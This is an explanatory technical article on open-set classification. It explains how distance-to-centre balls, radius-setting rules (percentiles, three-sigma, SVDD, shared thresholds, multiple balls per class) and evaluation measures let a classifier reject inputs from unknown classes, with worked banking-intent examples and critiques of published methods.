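# Distance-to-centre and radius thresholds for rejecting unknown classes in open-set classification

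## Open-set classification and why a class needs a boundary

Open-set classification is the task of sorting inputs into known classes, which have examples in the training data, and rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. An unknown class appears only when the classifier is in use. Most papers call this task open-set recognition.

Suppose a banking assistant sorts customers' messages by intent, meaning what the customer wants done, and its developers trained it on two intents, checking a balance and reporting a lost card. If a customer asks whether the bank would sponsor a school fair, an ordinary classifier must still choose one of those two intents, and the customer may end up with a blocked card. An open-set classifier can also output "unknown", which could send the message to a member of staff. Giving a known-class label to an input from an unknown class is called a false acceptance.

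Collecting examples of "everything else" can help, but it doesn't solve the problem. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave the task its first formal definition in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). They point out that developers can usually gather a fair sample of the class they care about, but that the things outside it are too many and too varied to model. The decision to reject therefore has to rest mostly on the known classes.

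Later evidence also comes from out-of-distribution detection, a broader task that looks for any departure from the training data, including a change of camera or writing style that leaves the classes the same. It usually requires only a yes-or-no answer. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-set recognition as a task that concerns only new classes and also requires the correct label for inputs from known ones.

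### Features, logits and softmax

A neural network usually reaches a label in three steps. It first turns the input into a feature vector, the list of numbers (often several hundred) that it computes before its final decision. Each such vector is a point in feature space, and training tends to put inputs of the same class near one another there. A last layer then takes weighted sums of the features to produce one logit per class, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. Softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ known classes into positive numbers that add up to one:

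$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 3 for "lost card" and 1 for "balance" into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The probabilities of the known classes add up to one, so no probability is left for "none of these". Zhang, Liu and Suen (2020), in *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition*, describe the softmax layer as dividing the whole space into a fixed number of classes, although the training examples occupy only a small part of it.

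A classifier that works with distances has the same trouble if it has no cut-off. The nearest-centre classifier averages the training feature vectors of each class to get a class centre $\mu_k$, and gives a new vector $x$ the label of the closest one:

$$c^* = \arg\min_k \, d(x, \mu_k)$$

Suppose feature space has two dimensions, with the balance centre at (0, 0) and the lost-card centre at (10, 0). The border between the classes is the vertical line halfway between the centres, and everything to the right of it is classified as "lost card". That includes the point (1000, 0), which is 990 units from the lost-card centre and 1,000 from the balance centre. The rule compares the two distances but doesn't check whether either is small. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) uses this classifier to illustrate the open-set problem, since it spreads the training labels over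 an unlimited region.

A radius sets the maximum distance from a class centre at which the classifier accepts an input for that class. Adding one makes the classifier reject points far from every centre. With a radius of 2, the acceptance region (the part of feature space where inputs receive a known-class label) shrinks from the entire plane to two discs.

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues made the objection to unlimited regions precise. Far from all training examples, they argue, there is no basis for preferring one label to another, so any label a classifier gives there carries a risk. They call this distant territory open space. Let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier recognises the class of interest and $f(x) = 0$ elsewhere. Let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both the training examples of the class and the open space $O$. The open space risk is then

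$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

The risk is the volume of open space that the classifier accepts, divided by the total volume it accepts. A risk of 0.9 means that nine tenths of the accepted space lies far from any training example. The formula doesn't include the probabilities of meeting particular unknown classes, because nobody knows them. Scheirer and colleagues offer it as one of several possible definitions.

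The full objective is to minimise $R_O(f) + \lambda R_E(f)$, where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and the constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of that error. The error term is needed because a classifier could keep $R_O$ at zero by accepting almost nothing.

The shape of the acceptance region decides how the risk behaves. A linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates one class from the rest by a plane with the widest possible margin, accepts a half-space: everything on one side of the plane. Take a ball of radius $r_y$ around the training data, a much larger ball of radius $r_o$ with the same centre, and a plane through that centre. In $d$ dimensions the half-space has an open space risk of

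$$1 - \left(\frac{r_y}{r_o}\right)^d$$

In two dimensions, with an outer circle ten times as wide as the inner one, that gives 0.99. The value approaches 1 as the outer circle grows. In a feature space of several hundred dimensions, it is practically 1 even when the outer sphere is only a little wider than the inner one.

As a remedy, Scheirer and colleagues proposed the 1-vs-set machine, which adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the slab between them. This helps with unknown inputs that lie beyond the known class, but the slab still extends infinitely sideways. In two dimensions it is a strip, and for a thin strip the same calculation gives a risk of roughly $1 - r_y/r_o$, or 0.9 with the circles above, again approaching 1 as the outer circle grows. The original paper gives the slab's risk as zero because it divides the slab's volume by the volume of the whole outer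 ball, and this ratio shrinks to zero as the ball expands. The definition requires dividing by the accepted volume instead, which makes the risk approach 1. Fei and Liu (2016) side with the definition in *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, objecting that both the half-space and the slab label an unlimited area as belonging to the class.

Their alternative is to put a ball around the centre of each known class and treat everything outside all the balls as unknown. A finite number of balls with finite radii has a finite total volume, however large $S_o$ becomes. If each ball stays within the region occupied by its training examples, the open space risk is zero.

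Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, put the same idea in more general form as the compact abating probability (CAP) model. In a CAP model the probability of class membership falls ("abates") as a point moves from the known data towards open space, so that a threshold on the probability cuts out a region of limited extent. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, write the matching definition of open space as

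$$O = S_o - \bigcup_{i} B_r(x_i)$$

where $B_r(x_i)$ is a ball of radius $r$ around the training example $x_i$. Open space is whatever those balls leave uncovered. They prove that a weighted sum of CAP models, with no negative weights, always has some threshold at which the open space risk is zero. They also warn that a classifier with that threshold may recognise little beyond its own training examples.

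A classifier can use distances and still leave a class unbounded. Softmax probabilities computed from distances to the class centres fail the CAP condition, because far from the data the nearest centre gets a probability near 1. Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, found a subtler case in the SVM with a radial basis function kernel. Its score is a constant plus a weighted sum of terms that fade with distance from the training examples, which means that only the constant remains far from the data. Ordinary training can produce a negative constant, which bounds the acceptance region, or a positive one, which makes the classifier accept everything beyond some distance.

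A bounded region prevents a classifier from accepting extremely distant inputs, but an unknown class is still accepted if its feature vectors fall inside a ball. The ball can also contain open space. If a known class forms two separate clusters, its average lies in the gap between them, and a ball wide enough to reach both clusters includes the gap. Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and the Unknown*, surveyed a decade of algorithms with provable bounds on the risk and still judged the techniques of the time insufficient, especially for deep networks. Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SmoothOperator*, argue that much of the remaining work is to improve the features, so that known classes occupy a compact, well-separated part of feature space and leave the rest free for unknowns.

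### Measuring an open-set classifier

Suppose ten messages reach the banking assistant, six from its two known classes and four from unknown ones. For each message, the assistant finds the nearest class centre and the distance to it.

| Message | True class | Nearest centre | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | balance | balance | 0.5 |
| 2 | balance | balance | 1.0 |
| 3 | balance | lost card | 1.5 |
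| 4 | lost card | lost card | 0.8 |
| 5 | lost card | lost card | 1.2 |
| 6 | lost card | lost card | 2.5 |
| 7 | unknown | balance | 1.8 |
| 8 | unknown | balance | 3.0 |
| 9 | unknown | lost card | 4.0 |
| 10 | unknown | lost card | 5.0 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random unknown input gets a higher rejection score than a random known one. Here the rejection score is the distance. Six known and four unknown messages make 24 pairs, and the unknown message is more distant in all but one, the pair of messages 7 and 6. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96. Random scores would give about 0.5.

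Message 3 counts as a success in that calculation because it lies close to a centre, even though it is the wrong centre. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) corrects for this. It plots the share of known inputs that the classifier accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown inputs that it accepts, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Papers usually report the area under this curve. In the example, message 3's four successful pairs no longer count, so the area drops to 19/24, or 0.79.

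Neither calculation used a radius. With a radius of 2, the assistant correctly labels messages 1, 2, 4 and 5 and rejects 8, 9 and 10, so its accuracy over known and unknown classes is 7 out of 10. It mislabels message 3, wrongly rejects message 6 and wrongly accepts message 7.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of all classes, with all unknowns counted as one class. A class's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision $P$ and recall $R$, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision is the share of inputs given the class's label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's inputs that receive the label. At a radius of 2, the two intents score 0.67 each and the unknown class scores 0.75, so macro F1 is 0.69.

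If the developers now choose a careless radius of 6, the assistant accepts everything:

| Measure | Radius 2 | Radius 6 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Area under OSCR | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy, known and unknown | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Macro F1 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

AUROC and OSCR measure how well the distances rank the inputs (OSCR also checks the labels), and neither changes with the radius the developers pick. Accuracy and macro F1 measure how well the chosen radius works. *Towards Effective Open-set Graph Class-incremental Learning* (2025) gives a fair reason for preferring the measures without a threshold: only some of the methods it compares come with an explicit one. But a working system must still decide about each input, so someone has to set a threshold, as Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) remark in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*. A high AUROC is no evidence that anyone can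 find a good radius from the known classes alone.

The measures that do test a threshold also have weaknesses. Accuracy depends on the mix of known and unknown inputs. If 900 of 1,000 test inputs are unknown, a classifier that rejects everything scores 90%. Van den Bergh and colleagues avoid this by using operational open-set accuracy, which gives known and unknown inputs equal weight. Geng and colleagues raise a more basic objection to macro F1 and would leave the unknowns out of the average. They argue that it makes no sense to credit a classifier with recognising an "unknown" class when it has no training examples of one. Fei and Liu instead treat the unknowns as one more class, so the same classifier gets a different score under each convention.

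How a threshold is chosen also matters, because one that depends on the test data is not available to someone deploying the system. *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-First Adaptation* (2026), on identifying radio transmitters from their signals, reports false acceptance both at a threshold set beforehand on validation data and at one that keeps exactly 90% of the known test inputs.

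Openness describes the test and says nothing about the classifier. Scheirer and colleagues computed it from the numbers of classes in training, in testing and among those to be recognised. Geng and colleagues noticed that this can come out negative (with 10, 15 and 3 classes respectively, for instance) and dropped the last number:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{training classes} + \text{testing classes}}}$$

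A test with no unknown classes has an openness of 0. Training on 10 letters of the alphabet and testing on all 26 gives an openness of $1 - \sqrt{20/36}$, about 25%. Openness depends only on the number of classes, but how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones can matter as much. The three ImageNet tests that van den Bergh and colleagues use become harder as the unknown classes become closer in meaning to the known ones.

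On that letter-recognition task, Geng and colleagues compared older methods by an F score over the known classes only. As openness rose from 0 to 25%, the 1-vs-set machine, whose slab is unbounded, fell from 82 to 42 points out of 100. An SVM built on the CAP model fell only from 96 to 86. The two methods differ in more than their boundaries, since the CAP method also uses a non-linear kernel. Its one-class component, which also has a bounded region, dropped to 73 when used alone.

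## The class model: a centre, a radius and a rule for accepting inputs

A developer who puts a ball around each known class must choose its centre, its radius, and a rule for turning distances into a label or a rejection. *Toward an Efficient Multi-class Classification in an Open Universe* (Dhifli and Diallo, 2016) describes Galaxy-X, a method that uses a simple option at almost every step. Galaxy-X works on any list of numbers, including raw pixel values, so it doesn't need a neural network.

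### From training examples to a label

Like the nearest-centre classifier, Galaxy-X uses the mean $\mu_k$ of each known class $k$ as its centre. The radius is the distance from the centre to the farthest training example of the class:

$$r_k = \max_{i \in \text{class } k} d(x_i, \mu_k)$$

When the radius is the largest distance from the centre to any training example of the class, the ball contains all of that class's training examples. A single stray or mislabelled example can enlarge the ball, which is one reason to use a percentile of the distances instead.

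Galaxy-X then gives a new input $x$ an acceptance score for each class:

$$\phi_k(x) = 1 - \frac{d(x, \mu_k)}{r_k}$$

The score is 1 at the centre, 0 on the boundary and negative outside. With a radius of 2, an input at distance 0.5 scores 0.75 and an input at distance 3 scores −0.5. Dividing the distance by the radius puts tight and loose classes on the same scale.

The classes with a score of at least zero are the candidates. If there are none, Galaxy-X rejects the input, and if there is only one, it assigns that class. If there are several, the input lies where balls overlap, and Galaxy-X trains an ordinary classifier on only those classes to choose between them. Dhifli and Diallo use a linear SVM for this, though any classifier would do. This local classifier can't reject inputs, so an unknown input that lands in an overlap always gets a known-class label.

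Galaxy-X also has a softening parameter $\delta$, which changes the size of all the balls:

$$\varphi_k(x) = 1 - \frac{d(x, \mu_k)}{r_k + \delta}$$

A positive $\delta$ makes room for class members that differ slightly from the training examples, while a negative $\delta$ keeps out unknowns near the boundary and reduces the overlaps. Dhifli and Diallo's formula adds $\delta$ to the radius, but their text describes $\delta = -0.3$ as a 30% cut. A radius of 3 would shrink to 2.7 under the formula and to 2.1 under the text.

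They also prove that Galaxy-X never does worse than the classifier it uses in the overlaps. If $\delta$ is large enough, all the balls overlap, so Galaxy-X rejects nothing and the local classifier handles every input. But the proof assumes the best $\delta$ for the evaluation in question, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who has only known classes to tune on.

### Galaxy-X on digits and faces

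Dhifli and Diallo tested the method on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits and on the Olivetti faces, 400 pictures of 40 people. They held out some classes as unknowns and ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest, adding every image of the held-out classes to each test fold. They repeated this for up to ten random choices of held-out classes. Their main measure is an F1 score averaged over classes, with more weight on classes that have more test images.

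One version of Galaxy-X used a fixed $\delta$ of −0.3, and another used a $\delta$ tuned separately for each number of held-out classes. On the digits, both versions beat the 1-vs-set machine and a plain linear SVM whenever there were unknown classes. They also beat a two-step system in which a one-class SVM fits a single boundary around all the known classes and an ordinary SVM labels whatever falls inside. The digits form well-separated clusters, which suits a method that encloses each class in a ball.

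The faces are harder because the classes overlap and each person has only ten pictures. The tuned version still came first in every test with unknown people. But the version with $\delta = -0.3$ did worse than the plain SVM, which rejects nothing, when only four of the 40 people were held out. Dhifli and Diallo think this test needed larger balls.

Dhifli and Diallo very probably used the test scores to choose $\delta$ for the tuned version. They searched from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 for each number of held-out classes, describe the chosen value as the one with the highest F-measure, and mention no validation set. Their formal definition would choose $\delta$ on the training examples, but the formula as printed counts correct decisions and then minimises that count, so it can't be what they ran. The fixed value of −0.3 isn't clearly independent of the test either, since they give no reason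 for choosing it and on the digits it nearly matches the tuned value in every setting. The experiments are decent evidence that balls of a good size work on these data, but they don't show how to find that size without examples of unknown classes.

With eight known people and 32 unknown ones, the fixed version reached a weighted F-measure of almost 95%. If the unknowns count as one class, a classifier that rejects every picture would score 93%. Each test fold holds 16 pictures of known people and 320 of unknown people, so this classifier would have an F1 of 0.976 on the unknown class, which carries 95% of the weight, and zero on all the others.

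### Fitting the centre and the radius together

The Galaxy-X ball is not generally the smallest ball that encloses the class, although Dhifli and Diallo call it the minimum bounding hypersphere. For example, four training examples on a line at 0, 0, 0 and 4 have a mean of 1, and the farthest example is 3 away from it, so the Galaxy-X ball runs from −2 to 4. The smallest enclosing ball has its centre at 2 and a radius of 2, so it runs from 0 to 4.

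The mean always lies inside the smallest enclosing ball, so the Galaxy-X radius is at most twice the smallest possible radius. The difference still matters in many dimensions, because volume grows as the radius raised to the number of dimensions. A radius 1.5 times as large, as in the example, gives 2.25 times the area in two dimensions and about 58 times the volume in ten.

The smallest ball does not necessarily have the better centre, because that centre depends only on the extreme examples. Here it lies 2 units from every example. If a developer reduces the radius to 1, the ball around the mean still contains the three examples at 0, while the ball around the point 2 contains none.

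Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, fit the centre and the radius together and allow some training examples to fall outside. Their method (SVDD) looks for the centre $a$ and radius $R$ that solve

$$\min_{R,\,a,\,\xi} \; R^2 + C \sum_{i=1}^{l} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $l$ is the number of training examples, and $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the squared distance of example $i$ exceeds $R^2$. It is zero for examples inside the ball. The constant $C$ is the price of leaving examples outside. If $C$ is high, the best ball stretches to include a distant example; if $C$ is low, it is cheaper to shrink the ball and pay for that example. For the four points above, the solutions are:

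| $C$ | Centre | Radius | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | 1 | 0 | the point 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 to 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 to 3.2 |
| 0.5 or more | 2 | 2 | 0 to 4 |

Chang, Lee and Lin prove in *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description* that both ends of this table hold for any data. When $C$ is greater than 1, SVDD gives the smallest enclosing ball. When $C$ is less than $1/l$, the centre is the class mean and the radius is zero, so the model rejects everything except the mean. The optimisation problem usually solved to find the ball has no solution when $C$ is this small, and users of the software that Chang and colleagues maintain have run into this.

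Between the extremes, $C$ limits how many training examples can fall outside the ball. The centre is a weighted average of the examples, with weights that add up to one. Examples strictly inside the ball have a weight of zero and those outside have a weight of exactly $C$, so at most $1/C$ examples can be outside. With 100 examples and $C = 0.1$, at most ten can be outside.

Tax and Duin also allow a kernel, a function that implicitly moves the data into another space, where a ball can correspond to a much more flexible shape around the original data. If there are examples of inputs the class should exclude, SVDD can use them to tighten the boundary. But SVDD describes one class at a time, so fitting it separately to each known class doesn't prevent the balls from overlapping.

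### When the nearest centre belongs to a ball that rejects the input

When each class has its own radius, one class can accept an input that is closer to another class's centre. Suppose class A has centre (0, 0) and radius 3, and class B has centre (4, 0) and radius 1. The input (2.5, 0) is 2.5 from A's centre, so it is inside A's ball, and 1.5 from B's centre, so it is outside B's ball.

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, find the nearest centre and then check only the boundary of that class. They use ellipsoids (balls stretched along some directions), but the rule works the same way for balls. In this example, the rule rejects the input because B's centre is nearest and the distance to it, 1.5, is greater than B's radius. They reason that an input outside the nearest class's boundary is almost certainly outside every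 other boundary too, but this input is inside another class's boundary.

Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) learn the radii by gradient descent and state a different rule in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*. Their equation 11 rejects an input if it is outside all the balls and otherwise gives it the label of the nearest centre. As written, this labels the input B, even though only A's ball contains it. That is hard to defend as a deliberate choice, so they may have assumed that the nearest centre always belongs to a ball that contains the input.

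Galaxy-X labels the input A, since A is the only candidate. Picking the class with the smallest ratio $d/r$, provided the ratio is at most 1, also gives A, because the ratio is 0.83 for A and 1.5 for B. This second rule is the same as picking the class with the highest acceptance score, and it needs no local classifier.

Li, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary*, take the nearest centre among the balls that contain the input, which again gives A. *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the smallest value of $d^2 - r^2$ and accepts the input if that value is negative. The difference is −2.75 for A and 1.25 for B, so the label is again A.

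These last four rules agree whenever exactly one ball contains the input. They can disagree in an overlap. If B's radius grows from 1 to 2, both balls contain (2.5, 0):

| Rule | B has radius 1 | B has radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centre, then its own boundary (Zou and colleagues) | unknown | B |
| Nearest centre, if any ball accepts (Zhang and colleagues, as written) | B | B |
| Nearest centre among accepting balls (Li and colleagues) | A | B |
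| Smallest $d/r$ | A | B |
| Smallest $d^2 - r^2$ | A | A |
| Galaxy-X | A | local classifier decides |

For the input in the overlap, $d/r$ is 0.83 for A and 0.75 for B, while $d^2 - r^2$ is −2.75 for A and −1.75 for B. Subtracting the squared radius favours the larger ball more strongly here than dividing by the radius does. With subtraction, the border between two classes is a flat plane through the points where their spheres cross.

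Checking only the nearest centre is the strictest of these rules. It can lower false acceptance, but it also rejects members of a wide class that lie closer to the centre of a narrow one. The other five rules accept any input inside at least one ball and reject the rest, so the choice among them affects the labels of known inputs but not how many unknowns are accepted.

If all classes have the same radius, the ball around the nearest centre contains the input whenever any ball does. All the distance rules in the table then give the same answer. Only Galaxy-X can differ, because of its local classifier.

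### One threshold for all classes

The Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm (NNO), which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2015, has this property. It compares every distance with a single threshold $\tau$. Its score for class $k$ is

$$\hat f_k(x) = \frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{m}{2}+1\right)}{\pi^{m/2}\,\tau^m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\|W^\top x - W^\top \mu_k\|\right)$$

The matrix $W$ is learned from the training data and maps feature vectors into a space of $m$ dimensions, where NNO measures distances. $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The fraction in front is one divided by the volume of a ball of radius $\tau$. Bendale and Boult include it to make the score integrate to one, but the score integrates to $1/(m+1)$ instead. The fraction doesn't affect any decision, because it is the same positive number for every class. The rest of the formula is Galaxy-X's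 acceptance score with $\tau$ in place of each class's radius. NNO picks the class with the highest score and rejects the input if no score is positive.

A shared threshold makes it easy to add classes. Once people have labelled examples of a new class, NNO adds the mean of those examples to its list of centres. It doesn't need to estimate a radius for the class, which would be unreliable with only a few examples. However, a shared threshold fits poorly when some classes are more spread out than others. If A's examples reach 3 units from their centre and B's reach only 1, a threshold of 2 rejects the outer part of A and accepts unknown inputs that fall between 1 and 2 units from B's centre.

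To set the threshold, Bendale and Boult split the training classes into groups and treated some classes as unknown. Among the thresholds with at least 90% recall, they chose the one with the best F1, $\tau = 5000$ in the units of their learned distance. They then tested NNO on ImageNet photographs, using up to 500 known and 500 unknown categories.

With all 1,000 categories in the test, NNO's reported improvement over the ordinary nearest-centre classifier was almost 74%, and its performance was close to that classifier's when there were no unknowns. The 1-vs-set machine is a more informative comparison, because the nearest-centre classifier never rejects an input. The 1-vs-set machine was slightly better than NNO with 50 known classes and worse with 200. These results don't compare the shared threshold with separate radii on the same features.

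### Several balls per class

Giving each class its own radius doesn't help when a class has a gap in the middle. Suppose the banking assistant's "lost card" messages form two clusters, one about theft and one about cards left somewhere. The clusters have centres at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and each has a radius of 1. If they contain the same number of messages, the class mean is (0, 0), and a single ball around it needs a radius of 6 to cover both clusters. That ball has 18 times the area of the two clusters combined.

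The standard way to find several centres is k-means clustering. The developer chooses the number of clusters and their starting centres. The algorithm assigns each example to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats until the centres stop moving. Each cluster then gets its own radius, which defines a ball around its centre, and an input inside any ball gets the class's label. In the extreme case, every training example has its own ball, and the acceptance region is the union of balls that Bendale and Boult exclude from open space.

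K-means requires someone to choose the number of clusters, and Li and colleagues object that a preset number limits how well the clusters can follow the structure of each class. Their method, MOGB, lets the number depend on the data. It starts with one ball around the training examples of all classes and splits any ball in which the most common class makes up less than 90% of the examples, unless the ball is too small. To split a ball, it picks one random example of each class present and assigns the rest to the nearest of these. It then keeps only the balls that are pure enough and contain enough examples. Each ball's centre is the mean of its examples, and its radius is their average distance from that mean.

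This procedure splits a ball when it mixes known classes, even if the ball has no gap. A ball that holds only the two "lost card" clusters is already pure, so MOGB leaves it whole, including the empty space between them. Li and colleagues designed the method partly to keep out unknowns that fall inside a class, but under this criterion it excludes a gap only if examples of another known class cause the split.

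The tests of MOGB used three sets of short texts: programming questions from StackOverflow, voice commands (SNIPS) and bank customers' queries (BANKING). When a quarter of the classes were known, MOGB was 4 to 9 points more accurate than the adaptive decision boundary, which has one ball per class. When three quarters were known, its lead was 1 to 2 points.

MOGB also trains the features differently, by pulling each example towards the nearest centre of its own class, so the number of balls isn't the only difference. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by removing each part in turn. This is the accuracy in per cent with a quarter of the classes known:

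| Features | Balls per class | StackOverflow | SNIPS | BANKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | one | 86.3 | 60.3 | 78.8 |
| Ordinary training | several | 85.7 | 62.6 | 77.4 |
| MOGB training | one | 82.4 | 62.6 | 81.1 |
| MOGB training | several | 91.5 | 68.0 | 83.1 |

With ordinary features, using several balls per class improved results on SNIPS and slightly worsened them on the other two datasets. Gains were clear only with features trained to form several clusters per class. This makes it doubtful that developers can improve an existing network just by splitting its classes into more balls.

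The number of balls also affects performance. On BANKING with 39 known classes, keeping even the smallest balls gave 314, about eight per class. Performance was best with 104 balls and fell when a stricter size limit left only 43, though the differences were small across the range. Li and colleagues explain that too many balls can cover too much of the space, while too few leave parts of the known classes uncovered.

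A later comparison is much less favourable. Zou and colleagues reran MOGB and the adaptive decision boundary on a common platform, with five random seeds. Averaged over tests with a quarter, half and three quarters of the classes known, macro F1 was:

| Dataset | One ball per class | MOGB |
|---|---|---|
| BANKING | 80.0 | 69.9 |
| OOS (150 intents) | 84.6 | 73.1 |
| StackOverflow | 83.7 | 77.5 |

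One known difference is the radius, which the paper by Li and colleagues defines as the average distance from the centre. Zou and colleagues, who worked from the released code, list it as the largest distance. With the largest distance, a single outlier can again inflate a ball, and there are more balls that this can affect. But nobody has isolated the effect of this change, so it may explain only part of the gap. In the original comparison, Li and colleagues copied the adaptive decision boundary's scores from the earlier paper instead of running the method again. The rerun is therefore the fairer comparison of the two programs, though it doesn't show how well MOGB would do with the radius its paper describes.

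## Setting the radius from the distances of known examples

The simplest ways to choose a radius use only the distances from a class centre to known examples of that class. Suppose ten "lost card" messages lie at distances of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 and 4.0 from their centre. The message at 4.0 could be mislabelled, or it could be a genuine "lost card" message in unusual words, and it is impossible to tell which from the distances alone.

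| Rule | Radius | Messages inside | Volume in ten dimensions (90th percentile = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.45 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 90th percentile | 1.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Maximum | 4.0 | 10 | 2,900 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | 4.11 | 10 | 3,900 |

Raising the radius from the 90th percentile to the maximum distance includes one more message and makes the ball's volume about 2,900 times as large. False acceptances won't necessarily rise by the same factor, because unknown inputs aren't spread evenly through feature space, but that is a lot of extra space to accept on the evidence of one message.

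Setting the radius at a percentile of the distances lets the developer decide in advance what share of the known examples to reject. When there are few examples, the percentile's value depends on how it is calculated. In the table, the 90th percentile is the ninth smallest of the ten distances, but software that interpolates between the ninth and the tenth can return 2.02, which triples the volume. Without interpolation, the 95th percentile of ten distances is the maximum.

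### The three-sigma rule

The last rule in the table sets the radius of class $k$ from the mean $m_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ of its distances:

$$r_k = m_k + 3 s_k$$

Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, set thresholds from the distances of known examples to recognise drones by their radio signals. They use Mahalanobis distance, which scales distance by the spread of the data in each direction. Their classifier finds the nearest of 18 known drone types and accepts the signal if its distance is below that type's threshold.

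Liu and colleagues describe the threshold as a 99.7% boundary, which is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean on either side. A radius excludes only distances more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the expected coverage (the share of a known class's examples within its radius) is 99.87% if the distances are normally distributed. They assume this and list it among the points that need further checking.

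For an arbitrary distribution, the rule guarantees a much lower coverage of 90%. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+k^2)$ of any distribution lies $k$ or more standard deviations above the mean, which is 10% for $k = 3$. A class reaches this limit if 90% of its examples are at distance 1 and the rest are at distance 2. The mean is then 1.1, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the threshold is 2, so a rule that accepts only distances below the threshold rejects 10% of the class.

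Coverage should be higher than that for most classes. If the features are normally distributed, the Mahalanobis distances are somewhat skewed, but a radius three standard deviations above the mean distance still covers about 99.4% of examples in two dimensions, and coverage approaches 99.9% as dimensions are added. Separate clusters and outliers are a bigger problem than mild skewness.

An outlier also inflates the standard deviation used to detect it. In the example, the distant message raises the radius from 2.17 to 4.11, which is larger than the message's own distance of 4. If that distance were 40, the radius would grow to 40.01 and still include it. No example in a set of $n$ can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above the mean (using the population formula, which divides by $n$), so with ten or fewer examples the three-sigma radius always reaches the farthest one.

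Liu and colleagues report that their classifier rejected signals from six unknown drone types. They tested only one split of the drones into known and unknown, and didn't compare the three-sigma threshold with any other. The result is some evidence that the three-sigma rule can work on well-separated features, but doesn't show that it works better than a percentile threshold.

### Smaller radii for easily confused classes

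A fixed percentile treats an isolated class and a crowded one alike. Xian, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *UDFS*, adjust it for each class. Their system identifies websites from encrypted traffic, using the amounts of data sent in each direction. It starts with a percentile of the training distances, $r_c^{\text{base}}$, and multiplies it by a factor:

$$r_c = r_c^{\text{base}} \, (1 - a \tanh z_c)$$

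Computing $z_c$ starts with the ratio of the average distance within the class to its average distance to other classes. A high ratio means that the class is spread out, close to other classes, or both. The value $z_c$ is the number of standard deviations by which this ratio exceeds the average over all known classes. The tanh function maps $z_c$ to a value between −1 and 1, so the constant $a$ limits how far the radius can move.

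With the example's 90th percentile of 1.8 and an illustrative $a$ of 0.2, a class with $z_c = 1$ gets a radius of 1.53, which leaves six of the ten messages inside, while a class with $z_c = -1$ gets a radius of 2.07, which leaves nine inside. Galaxy-X instead uses the same softening parameter setting for every class.

The adjustment assumes that a class easily confused with other known classes is also easily confused with unknown ones. It is also purely relative, because the values of $z_c$ average zero. Even if every known class resembles the unknowns, some radii shrink while others grow.

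The results fit this concern. In a test on 20 websites with distinct traffic patterns and about 10,000 unseen sites, the system reached a macro F1 of 85.6. In another, on ten GitHub repositories with similar patterns and 90 unseen repositories, macro F1 was 54.9, with average recall of 92.7% but average precision of only 44.9%. Radii that accept most known traffic but also a lot of unknown traffic would produce this combination of high recall and low precision. Xian and colleagues report neither the percentile nor the value of $a$, and they didn't test the system without the adjustment, so the adjustment's contribution is unclear.

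### Why training distances are too small

Percentiles of training distances have another problem: new examples of a class tend to lie farther from its centre than the training examples do. One reason is that the centre is the mean of the training examples, so each of them has pulled it a little closer to itself. If a class has $n$ training examples with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $m$ dimensions, the expected squared distances from the centre are

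$$m\sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ for a training example and } m\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ for a new one.}$$

With ten training examples, a new example is typically about 11% farther from the centre than the training examples are. Small differences like this matter in many dimensions because distances there vary little around their typical value. With 50 training examples and 768 independent, normally distributed features of equal variance, a radius set at the 95th percentile of the training distances covers only about 80% of new examples. The effect is weaker with real features, which vary along fewer independent directions.

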